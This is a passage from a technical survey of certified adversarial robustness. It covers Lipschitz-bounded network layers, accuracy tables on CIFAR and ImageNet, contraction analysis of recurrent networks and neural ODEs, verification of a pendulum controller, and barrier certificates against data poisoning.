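It remains to show that D − θᵀθ is positive semidefinite. Let g_ij be the entries of θᵀθ. For any vector z, zᵀθᵀθz is at most Σ |g_ij||z_i||z_j|, and |z_i||z_j| is at most ½(z_i² + z_j²). Summing these bounds shows that zᵀθᵀθz is at most Σ d_i z_i² = zᵀDz. For example, if θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), then d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 3. The difference D − θᵀθ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its quadratic form is (z₁ − z₂)².

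With one input, θ = 1, b = 0 and ReLU, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so it reaches its Lipschitz bound of 1. The two-layer ReLU network for |x| in an earlier section had weight matrices of norm √2, and scaling both to norm 1 reduces its output to |x|/2. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region.

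### Orthogonal layers

Many competing designs use no control theory. They make each weight matrix W orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I, so multiplying by W preserves the length of every vector. The matrix exponential exp(A) and the Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ both produce such a matrix when A = θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, A contains one free number a, and the Cayley transform rotates the plane by an angle of 2·arctan|a|.

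The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) needs less computation. It uses W = θD^(−½), with the same D as the residual layer. The norm of W is at most 1, again because D − θᵀθ is positive semidefinite. For convolutions, designers often apply such maps in the Fourier domain, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency.

The product of norms is exact for a chain of orthogonal matrices with no activations between them. Adding ReLU between them can make it loose, because ReLU may remove changes that the matrices preserve.

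### The sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester parameterised the whole-network LMI that LipSDP solves. Any matrix of the form PPᵀ is positive semidefinite, so they set the LMI's matrix equal to PPᵀ and looked for a P that gives it the required pattern. Non-zero blocks may appear only on or next to the diagonal, and the diagonal blocks for the hidden layers, 2Λ_k, must be diagonal matrices.

They gave each row of P two neighbouring blocks, −Ψ_kB_k and Ψ_kA_k, where Ψ_k is diagonal with positive entries and

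A_kA_kᵀ + B_kB_kᵀ = I.

The diagonal blocks of PPᵀ are then Ψ_k², which is diagonal as required, so Λ_k = ½Ψ_k². The neighbouring block has to equal −Λ_kW_k, and this determines the weights:

W_k = 2Ψ_k⁻¹B_kA_(k−1)ᵀΨ_(k−1).

An extended Cayley transform supplies A and B. It takes any square matrix X and any matrix Y of suitable size, computes Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, and returns

Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) and Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

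When X and Y are single numbers, X cancels and Z = Y². If Y = ½, then A = 0.6 and B = −0.8, so A² + B² = 1.

Each W_k contains a B from its own layer and an A from the layer before. Grouping each A with the activation that precedes it gives a self-contained layer, with the activation sandwiched between two matrices:

h_out = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bh_in + b).

To check that this layer is 1-Lipschitz, let Δz be the change leaving the activations and w = BᵀΨΔz. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared output change is 2‖ΨΔz‖² − 2‖w‖². By the neuron inequalities, ‖ΨΔz‖² is at most √2·w·Δh_in, so

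‖Δh_out‖² ≤ 2√2·w·Δh_in − 2‖w‖² = ‖Δh_in‖² − ‖Δh_in − √2·w‖².

The right side cannot exceed ‖Δh_in‖².

With one input, Ψ = I, and the columns B = (1, −1)/√2 and A = (1, 1)/√2, the layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| without any scaling. Wang and Manchester proved that a feed-forward network satisfies the LipSDP condition if and only if its weights have the form above, so their map covers every network that LipSDP-Neuron could certify at the chosen bound.

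Brau and colleagues print the layer as Aᵀσ(Bx + b), without Ψ and the two factors of √2. That version is valid, but its Lipschitz constant is at most ½. A network of ten such layers would have a Lipschitz constant at least 1,024 times smaller than its certificate allows.

### What the matrix inequality adds

*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares satisfying the LMI with limiting the norm of each weight matrix, using a two-neuron tanh network that approximates a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. With weights that satisfy the LMI for a bound of 1, the network's output falls from 1.02 at zero to −0.03 at π/2, close to the cosine's 1 and 0. Both weight matrices have norm √2. When the researchers limited both norms to 1 and refitted the biases, the output fell only from 0.76 to 0.41.

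Wang and Manchester fitted larger networks to a square wave. The wave jumps between 0 and 1, so training pushes every network to become as steep as its bound permits. The table gives the steepest slope they found in each trained network, as a percentage of its certified bound.

| Certified bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
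| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

In the sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9. Limiting that product to 1 would have excluded this network.

The benefit carried over to images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wang and Manchester trained sandwich and orthogonal networks with 48 million parameters each. Without an attack, the sandwich networks were 57.5 per cent accurate and the orthogonal networks 52.2 per cent. A sandwich network with 26 million parameters had slightly lower certified accuracy than an SLL network with 236 million. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7 per cent of images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 23.0 per cent for an SLL network with 1.1 billion.

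### LipKernel

Wang and Manchester compute their convolutional layers in the Fourier domain, so the convolution wraps around the edges of the image. Running the trained network then requires either repeated Fourier transforms or kernels as large as the image. LipKernel instead describes the convolution as a system with a state, which lets it produce ordinary small kernels.

In one dimension, a kernel with three entries computes y_i = K₀u_i + K₁u_(i−1) + K₂u_(i−2). The state holds the two previous inputs. Updating the state only shifts these values, and the kernel entries appear only in the output equation. The layer's LMI contains a storage matrix P for this state. A finite sum first gives a P that makes the part of the LMI without the kernel positive definite, and the Cayley transform then gives kernel entries that satisfy the rest. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already worked out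 this case in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks*.

Images need a state for each direction, and the equation for P has no general solution in two dimensions. Pauli and colleagues found a solution for convolutions because the state in one direction develops independently of the other, so they could solve for that direction's part of P first. Training can set every row of the kernel freely except one, which the formula determines. Each layer also passes a matrix X_k to the next, as in the layer-wise LMIs. Large free entries make X_k small, which limits the next layer's weights.

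On a laptop, LipKernel layers took from under 1 to about 100 milliseconds to run, while sandwich and orthogonal layers in the Fourier domain took a hundred to a thousand times as long. With a Lipschitz bound of 2, clean accuracy was 97.7 per cent for orthogonal layers, 98.2 for LipKernel and 98.9 for sandwich layers. Certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 was 91.8, 93.6 and 95.4 per cent, in the same order. LipKernel is therefore a little less accurate than sandwich layers, but much faster. The accuracy tests used only handwritten digits, so they don't show how LipKernel performs on harder images.

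### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network that gives every class nearly the same score has valid certificates, but their radii are close to zero, so training also has to produce large enough margins. By the margin formula with L = 1, a radius of 36/255 (0.141) requires a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 108/255 requires 0.60.

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks to have large margins by raising the scores of the wrong classes. A simpler option is the hinge loss, which is √2·L·ε minus the margin, or zero once the margin is large enough for the target radius ε. Prach and Lampert, who designed AOL, use cross-entropy with an adjustable temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

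GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". The score of this class is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. For the photograph with scores of 7.1 for "cat" and 5.9 for "dog", and with L = 2, the extra class scores 6.3 at ε = 36/255, so "cat" still has the highest score and is certified. At ε = 0.5, the extra class scores 7.3, which is above "cat", so the prediction is not certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes therefore directly rewards certified answers.

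No loss can enlarge every margin without limit. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph are a distance of 2 apart and the network labels both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most 2. Some newer losses therefore concentrate on the margins where an increase is useful. EMMA requires the largest margin against the incorrect class closest to being predicted, and the loss of BRONet, a 2025 network, gives less weight to images whose margins are already large.

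### LipNeXt

The largest certified networks in recent comparisons use orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weights orthogonal by changing the optimiser instead of computing them from unconstrained parameters. Each update multiplies an orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. That exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. Because the updates are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. Once per pass through the training data, the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

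LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Averaging neighbouring pixels does not preserve all lengths, because it erases a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

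Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, so its slopes are always 1 or −1. Neither the matrices nor the activations shrink a small change, which removes much of the waste that the LMI-based layers were designed to avoid. The LMI's advantage is clearest with activations such as ReLU and tanh, which flatten part of their input.

### Certified accuracy on standard images

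The usual radii for CIFAR images are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 in the ℓ2 norm. Within the smallest, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a level each. Tests of empirical defences commonly use a much looser ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, over twelve times the smallest radius.

Hu and colleagues collected the following results for CIFAR-10, in per cent. "Generated data" means extra training images made by a diffusion model. Cayley is an orthogonal network from 2021, and BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections.

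| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236M | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
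| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The figures for CIFAR-100 are much lower.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 26M | No | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| SLL | 236M | No | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
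| BRONet | 68M | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

Wang and Manchester report slightly different figures for the same SLL network on CIFAR-100, including a clean accuracy of 46.5 per cent. Differences of about a point between rows may therefore not mean much.

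On ImageNet, researchers also use a radius of 1, which is common in work on randomised smoothing. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius. The earlier network LiResNet limits its Lipschitz bound through a penalty in the loss.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean (for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
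| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points over earlier work at 36/255, which is roughly the lead over an improved LiResNet with 38.3 per cent. In the same table, BRONet with generated data is only half a point behind the largest LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

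### How much came from data, scale and design

On CIFAR-10, extra data made the largest difference. Adding generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. Without the generated images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at the smallest radius but lowered it by 2.6 points at the largest. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

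Changing the design mattered less. At nearly equal size and without extra data, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 at 108/255. In a comparison of seven types of layer, all with generated data and between 59 and 83 million parameters, scores at 36/255 range from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent. The Cayley layer from 2021 reaches 77.7 per cent, up from 61.4 in its original network. Because the layer's formula stayed the same, most of this 16-point improvement must come from the newer architecture, the training method and the data. SLL, the only one of the seven that this section derives from an LMI, reaches 76.8 per cent. The comparison does not include sandwich layers, so it does not show whether their greater expressiveness would still help under these conditions.

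More training data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

Model size matters more on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes at a radius of 1, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 64 million to 1 billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping after about 64. On the full dataset, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is 8.2 percentage points ahead of LiResNet at this radius, but it is about 40 times as large, so its size probably accounts for much of the lead.

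### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the architecture used in language models and many image models, rely on attention. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. The weights depend on the dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

If three tokens are the single numbers s, c and −c, and all the layer's learned weights are 1, the new value of the first token is the average of s, c and −c with weights proportional to e^(s²), e^(sc) and e^(−sc). At s = 0, the three weights are equal and the average is 0. If s rises slightly, weight shifts from −c to c, and the average rises at the rate (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Since c can be any number, no finite L covers all inputs. A finite bound exists if the tokens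 have limited size, but it can grow with the square of that limit.

One remedy replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, the weights become proportional to 1, e^(−(s−c)²) and e^(−(s+c)²), so distant tokens have almost no influence, and the slope at s = 0 is at most 1.65 for every c. Brau and colleagues report that the general bound for this kind of attention gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another remedy is to rescale the attention scores. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, does this by using a scaled cosine similarity instead of the dot product. It also replaces the usual layer normalisation, which divides each token by the spread of its entries and so amplifies changes enormously when the entries are nearly equal.

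These designs have mainly made training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows the transformer's general layout, in which one step mixes positions and another mixes channels, but it mixes positions with shifts instead of attention. It has reached 2 billion parameters, though only as an image classifier. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of images and text to future work.

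## Recurrent networks, neural differential equations and feedback loops

The classifiers in the previous sections process each image independently. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as speech or sensor measurements, and carries a state from each step to the next, so an error in one input can affect every later output. Contraction and incremental stability, which are trivial for a feed-forward classifier, determine whether these errors die out or build up.

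### A small error at every step

The simplest recurrence has one number as its state:

x_(t+1) = a·x_t + u_t.

Start two copies in the same state and add a constant error e to the second copy's input. After t steps the gap between them is

e·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)).

If |a| < 1, this sum is at most 1/(1 − |a|) in size, so the gap never exceeds |e|/(1 − |a|). With a = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the gap is 0.65 after ten steps and never more than 1. With a = 1.01, the same error produces a gap of more than 1,400 after 500 steps.

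The bound also holds if the attacker varies the error from step to step, as long as its size never exceeds e. With a = −0.9, a constant error of 0.1 shifts the state by only about 0.05 in the long run, because its effects partly cancel. If the error instead alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the size of the shift approaches the full bound of 1.

Incremental gain compares whole sequences, so it can give a loose bound on the state at a single step. The gain of this recurrence is also 1/(1 − |a|), which is 10 for a = 0.9. A constant error of 0.1 over 10,000 steps has an ℓ2 norm of 10, so the gain alone limits the change in the final state only to 100, although the state can change by at most 1. A gain bound suits an attacker whose total change across the sequence is limited, while the bound above suits one who can make a small change at every step.

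### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extended this kind of guarantee to a large family of networks, called RENs. A REN has a state x, an input u and a vector w of neuron outputs. Leaving out the biases, each step computes

x_(t+1) = Ax_t + B₁w_t + B₂u_t,
w_t = σ(D₁₁w_t + C₁x_t + D₁₂u_t),

and the output is a linear function of x, w and u. Because w appears on both sides of the second equation, the neurons can feed into one another within a single step. An ordinary deep network is the special case in which each layer feeds only the next.

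Such an equation may have no solution or several. With one neuron, w = ReLU(2w − 1) holds for both w = 0 and w = 1, while w = ReLU(2w + 1) has no solution. If the neuron's weight on itself is below 1, the equation always has exactly one solution. With many neurons, it has exactly one solution if 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ is positive definite for some diagonal matrix Λ with positive diagonal entries.

The contraction condition combines a storage function with the neuron inequalities. Let v be the vector that enters the activations. For two copies with the same input, the condition requires a positive definite matrix P and a Λ of this kind such that

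Δx_tᵀPΔx_t − Δx_(t+1)ᵀPΔx_(t+1) − 2Δw_tᵀΛ(Δv_t − Δw_t) > 0

whenever Δx_t and Δw_t are not both zero. The last product is never negative for a real pair of trajectories, so the storage ΔxᵀPΔx must fall at every step. For a given network this is an LMI in P and Λ. Because Λ has one multiplier per neuron, the condition avoids the error in LipSDP-Network. As *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out, one block of the matrix already contains the condition for a unique w, so a network that passes the contraction test is automatically well defined.

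The network x_(t+1) = 0.5x_t − ReLU(x_t) has slope 0.5 for negative x and −0.5 for positive x, so the gap between any two trajectories at least halves at each step. The small-gain test can't show this. It requires a loop gain below 1, but the linear part can amplify the ReLU's output by a factor of 2 and the ReLU has a gain of 1, so the loop gain is 2. The contraction LMI does show that the network is contracting. With P = 1 and Λ = 1, its matrix has rows (0.75, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), which is positive definite. The LMI works here because it also uses the fact that the ReLU's slope is never negative.

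Revay and colleagues proved that every REN satisfying their contraction LMI also has a finite Lipschitz constant from input sequence to output sequence. Contraction alone does not ensure this (the earlier system ẋ = −x + u² is a counterexample), but in a REN the input passes only through linear maps and activations with slopes of at most 1. The constant may still be very large. A designer who wants a particular bound γ uses a larger LMI that includes the inputs and outputs, and can change its supply rate to require incremental passivity instead.

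As with the sandwich layer, the program builds the matrix in each of these LMIs from a free matrix X, as XᵀX + εI with a small positive ε, and reads the weights from its blocks. Every set of weights that training can reach therefore gives a contracting network, so training does not have to solve the LMIs.

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet, recorded by three accelerometers while a shaker on the wing vibrated the airframe. They trained models with about 118,000 parameters each to reproduce the measurements, including RENs, a standard recurrent network and an LSTM (a widely used recurrent design with a gated memory). They then used gradient ascent to search for pairs of inputs whose outputs differed most relative to the difference between the inputs. This search gives a lower bound on a model's true sensitivity. It gives no upper bound for the LSTM,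 but RENs built with a prescribed Lipschitz bound already have one.

### Implicit networks and changes to every pixel

An implicit network drops the sequence and keeps the equation that has to be solved. For an image u, it finds the x that satisfies

x = Φ(Ax + Bu + b),

where Φ applies an activation to each entry, and then computes the scores as Cx + c. Jafarpour (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Networks via Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory*, treats this x as the resting state of the system

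ẋ = −x + Φ(Ax + Bu + b).

If the system is contracting, it has exactly one resting state, which it approaches from any starting state. "Non-Euclidean" means that a norm such as ℓ∞ measures the distance between two states, which suits an attacker who may change every pixel slightly.

The condition is easy to check by hand in the ℓ∞ norm. Each neuron's sum is its weight on itself, with its sign, plus the absolute values of its weights from the other neurons, and μ is the largest of these sums. If the activations have slopes between 0 and 1 and μ < 1, the system is contracting.

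The effect of an input change follows in a few lines. Let D be the largest change in any neuron's output, and suppose that this neuron's output rises. Its activation never amplifies a change, so the number entering it must rise by at least D. The other neurons move by at most D, so that number can rise by at most μD + ‖B‖·‖Δu‖, where ‖B‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of B. Therefore D ≤ μD + ‖B‖·‖Δu‖, and

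D ≤ ‖B‖·‖Δu‖/(1 − μ).

This bound has the same form as the one for the scalar recurrence, but μ can be negative. Suppose each of two neurons has weight −3 on itself and 0.5 from the other, so μ = −2.5. If ‖B‖ = 2 and every pixel changes by up to 0.01, no neuron's value changes by more than 0.02/3.5, or about 0.006. Multiplying this by the largest row sum of C bounds the change in each score, and the class cannot change if the margin is more than twice that bound.

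### Neural differential equations as a defence

A residual layer computes x + h·f(x), which is one step of Euler's method for the differential equation ẋ = f(x) with step size h. A neural differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the stack of residual layers with the equation itself. The image is the starting state x(0), a network computes f, a numerical solver integrates the equation to some time T, and a final layer predicts the class from x(T). Control theorists have many ways to make differential equations stable, so several groups hoped that stable dynamics would also make classifiers robust.

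Lyapunov stability alone does not guarantee robustness to perturbations of a given size. It guarantees that trajectories which start close enough to a given one stay close to it, but it doesn't specify how close is enough. For example, the equation ẋ = x − x³ has stable resting points at 1 and −1. Suppose a classifier reports "cat" if the state ends near 1 and "dog" if it ends near −1. An image that starts at 0.01 ends near 1, and its trajectory is stable because sufficiently close starting points also end near 1. But every negative starting point ends near −1, so an attacker can change the answer by moving the image by only slightly more than 0.01.

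Contraction does bound the effect of a changed start, but it pulls all images together, including cats and dogs. At a contraction rate of 1, with C = 1, any two images are at least 148 times closer after five seconds. The Lipschitz constant falls, and so do the margins. A better choice for a classifier is an equation that never moves two states apart but need not bring them together, such as

ẋ = −Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

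Half the squared distance between two solutions changes at the rate −Δv·Δz, where Δx is the difference between the solutions, Δv = WΔx, and Δz is the difference in activation outputs. This rate is never positive, by the neuron inequality. The SLL layer from the previous section is closely related to one Euler step of the differential equation.

The proof covers the exact solution, but the network computes an approximation, so a certificate for a neural ODE has to cover the numerical solver too. For example, with W = 1, b = 0 and ReLU, an Euler step of size 3 gives x − 3·ReLU(x), which doubles the distance between positive inputs. For the general equation, a step of size h does not increase the distance between inputs if h‖W‖² ≤ 2.

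In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) designed a neural ODE with provably stable blocks. It held up well against PGD without adversarial training, but they found that its solver, which adapts its step size, was masking the gradients that PGD needs. The defence did much worse against a gradient-free attack. The stability theorem applied to the differential equation and gave no certified radius for the classifier, so it could not be used to check whether the PGD result was real.

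*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural ODE to keep its state inside a chosen set, then certifies that it does so under perturbations. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant. A proof of forward invariance need only examine the set's boundary, because a continuous trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave.

In a simple example, the image enters as a constant input rather than as the starting state. A single score s starts at 0.5 and follows ṡ = −s + g, where g is a number that a network computes from the image. The answer is "cat" as long as s stays above 0.1. At the boundary s = 0.1, ṡ = g − 0.1, so the score rises there and can't cross if g is above 0.1. If g = 0.4 for the original image and the network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, every change to the image shorter than 0.15 keeps g above 0.1, so 0.15 is a certified radius. FI-ODE has to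 verify this kind of condition over the boundary of a high-dimensional set. The method covers image classification, but its main application is control.

### Certifying a controller and its machine together

In a control loop, a network takes a machine's state as input and outputs a motor command, which changes the next state the network receives. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* trains such a controller together with a storage function V. The certificate requires that, for every permitted disturbance, the state never leaves the region where V is at most some level ρ, and that within this region V never rises by more than the supply rate allows.

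Training uses PGD to search for states and disturbances that violate either condition, then adjusts the controller and V to remove the violations. An extra term in the loss rewards a larger region. This stage is adversarial training and has the limits described earlier. After training, the method fixes the weights and passes both conditions to the verifier α,β-CROWN, which computes lower bounds over boxes of states and splits boxes where the bounds are too loose. A bisection then searches for the largest ρ that the verifier can confirm. PGD runs first at each candidate ρ, because a single counterexample rules out that ρ without the slower verification.

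The test case was an inverted pendulum, a 0.15 kg mass on a 0.5 m rod that a small motor had to keep upright. The motor's torque limit was 0.75 newton metres. In the first test, an outside disturbance could reach a tenth of that limit. The second test had no outside disturbance, but the motor's response could be wrong by up to 25 per cent. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second.

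| Method | Area with disturbance | Total time | Area with uncertain motor | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN before training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Training V only | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Training V and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The final region in the first test is 78 times as large as the LMI's, but most of the increase came from the verifier. With the same controller and the same V, α,β-CROWN certified an area 51 times as large, because it directly analysed the sine in the pendulum's equation and the motor's torque limit, whereas the LMI replaced both with sector bounds. Training then enlarged the certified area by 52 per cent. PGD found no violation in an area of 13.1, and the verifier certified about 95 per cent of that area.

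The certificate is incomplete in three ways. The verifier can prove only strict inequalities, so the method leaves out a small neighbourhood of the upright position, where both sides of the inequality are zero. The method also finds the box around each candidate region by sampling and adds a small margin, so part of the region that the samples missed could go unchecked. Finally, the proof covers a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, not the continuous motion of a pendulum.

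The gain bound is loose. In the long run, it limits the deviation from upright, with angle and speed combined, to 100 times the disturbance. At the largest disturbance, it allows a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5, which would be more than a full turn if it were all angle. The guarantee of staying inside the certified region is probably more useful to an engineer.

### Large networks in feedback loops

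The pendulum's controller had only eight neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* addresses loops with much larger networks. The most accurate approach uses a single LMI covering the machine and every neuron, but this LMI becomes too big for deep networks. The approach that needs the least computation replaces the network with its Lipschitz constant and applies the small-gain test, which cannot certify even the stable one-neuron loop x_(t+1) = 0.5x_t − ReLU(x_t).

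The new method lies between the two, using layer-by-layer Lipschitz algorithms for most of the network and a detailed description only where the network connects to the machine. The size of the remaining LMI depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the depth. For a network with 50 layers of 100 neurons, a full LMI includes all 5,000 neurons, while the reduced one includes only the last 200. The method alternates between updating the network's part and the machine's part to tighten the bound, and it includes the small-gain test as a special case.

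The analysis is incremental, meaning that it compares two trajectories, because biases and outside disturbances can shift the loop's resting state or remove it altogether. This avoids having to know where that state is. But the paper warns that two trajectories can approach each other without settling anywhere. For example, the recurrence x_(t+1) = ln(1 + e^(x_t)), started from 0, reaches ln(1 + t) after t steps and grows without bound, while the gap between any two trajectories shrinks to zero. Also requiring at least one trajectory to converge rules this out.

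### Why physical specifications suit these guarantees

An engineer can measure the largest gust or motor error a machine is likely to meet and can say which angles and speeds are safe, and both sets of limits are regions in the space the certificate uses. Nobody can measure the ℓ2 radius within which a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so researchers choose 36/255 by convention.

Passivity also suits a robot arm better than an image classifier, where it depends on an arbitrary pairing of pixels with scores. For the arm, the product of a force and the velocity at the same point is mechanical power, so a passivity bound limits the energy the arm can deliver to whatever it touches. Revay and colleagues mention such physical interaction as a use for passive networks.

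The closed-loop pendulum is also easier to verify because it has only four state variables, two for the pendulum and two for the controller, whereas a CIFAR image has 3,072 values. A verifier can divide a four-dimensional region into much smaller boxes. But the engineer needs an accurate model of the machine, because a certificate computed with the wrong mass or friction may not hold for the real machine.

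### Barrier certificates for the training process

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to training in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. They consider data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the finished network performs badly. They treat the weights θ as the state of a system and each training step as one step of its motion, and they call weights unsafe if their test accuracy is more than a chosen amount below that of a network trained on clean data.

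A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that separates the unsafe states from those the system can reach. Here it has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative for all starting weights.
2. B is positive for all unsafe weights.
3. If B is zero or negative before a training step, it is still so afterwards, whatever permitted poisoning the attacker uses.

It follows step by step that training never reaches unsafe weights. But no one can check the third condition directly for a realistic network, because it covers every permitted poisoning and every set of weights where B is not positive. Taheri and colleagues therefore train a second network to act as B, using weights from thousands of poisoned training runs, and test it on new runs. If B fails on more than a share ε of such runs, the chance that it passes N independent tests is at most (1 − ε)^N. After 1,800 successful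 tests, they can be 99.99 per cent confident that B fails on at most about 0.5 per cent of such runs.

For handwritten digits, they considered an attacker who uses PGD to alter every training image. They certified that the network keeps 90 per cent accuracy up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.13. The largest attack it withstood in the sampled runs had a radius of 0.14. The experiment required 5,800 training runs, 4,000 of them to train B.

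Taheri and colleagues describe this as a guarantee against worst-case poisoning, but their theorem allows failures in a share ε of scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the tests. A real attacker does not draw attacks at random and would look for one in the remaining 0.5 per cent, or use a method missing from the sampled runs. The result is a careful statistical test of known attacks, not a certificate in the sense used here. The figures of 0.13 and 0.14 are close, but this doesn't change the conclusion because both come from the same kinds of attack.

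*Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) also accounts for randomness in training, such as the order of the data. B may now change with time. It must start at no more than 1 − ρ, be at least 1 for unsafe weights at the end of training, and not rise on average at any step. If B is also never negative, its average at the end is at least the probability of unsafe weights, so that probability is at most 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.95, for example, training ends safely at least 95 per cent of the time. This argument is sound if the conditions hold everywhere, but the method again learns B with a neural network and checks it only by sampling.

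*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss function that covers whole sets of states instead of sampled points, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid. In the method of Taheri and colleagues, a loss of zero means only that B is correct on the sampled weights. However, the set-based method needs the system's equations, and it has so far been used for ordinary dynamical systems, not for training a network.

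*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* offers provable guarantees for a model trained on manipulated data without changing the learning algorithm. Taheri and colleagues object that interval bounds carried through training tend to loosen as the steps accumulate. The weights act as the state in the scalar recurrence, so the bound grows with the length of training unless each step shrinks the uncertainty left by the previous ones.

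## What a valid certificate leaves open

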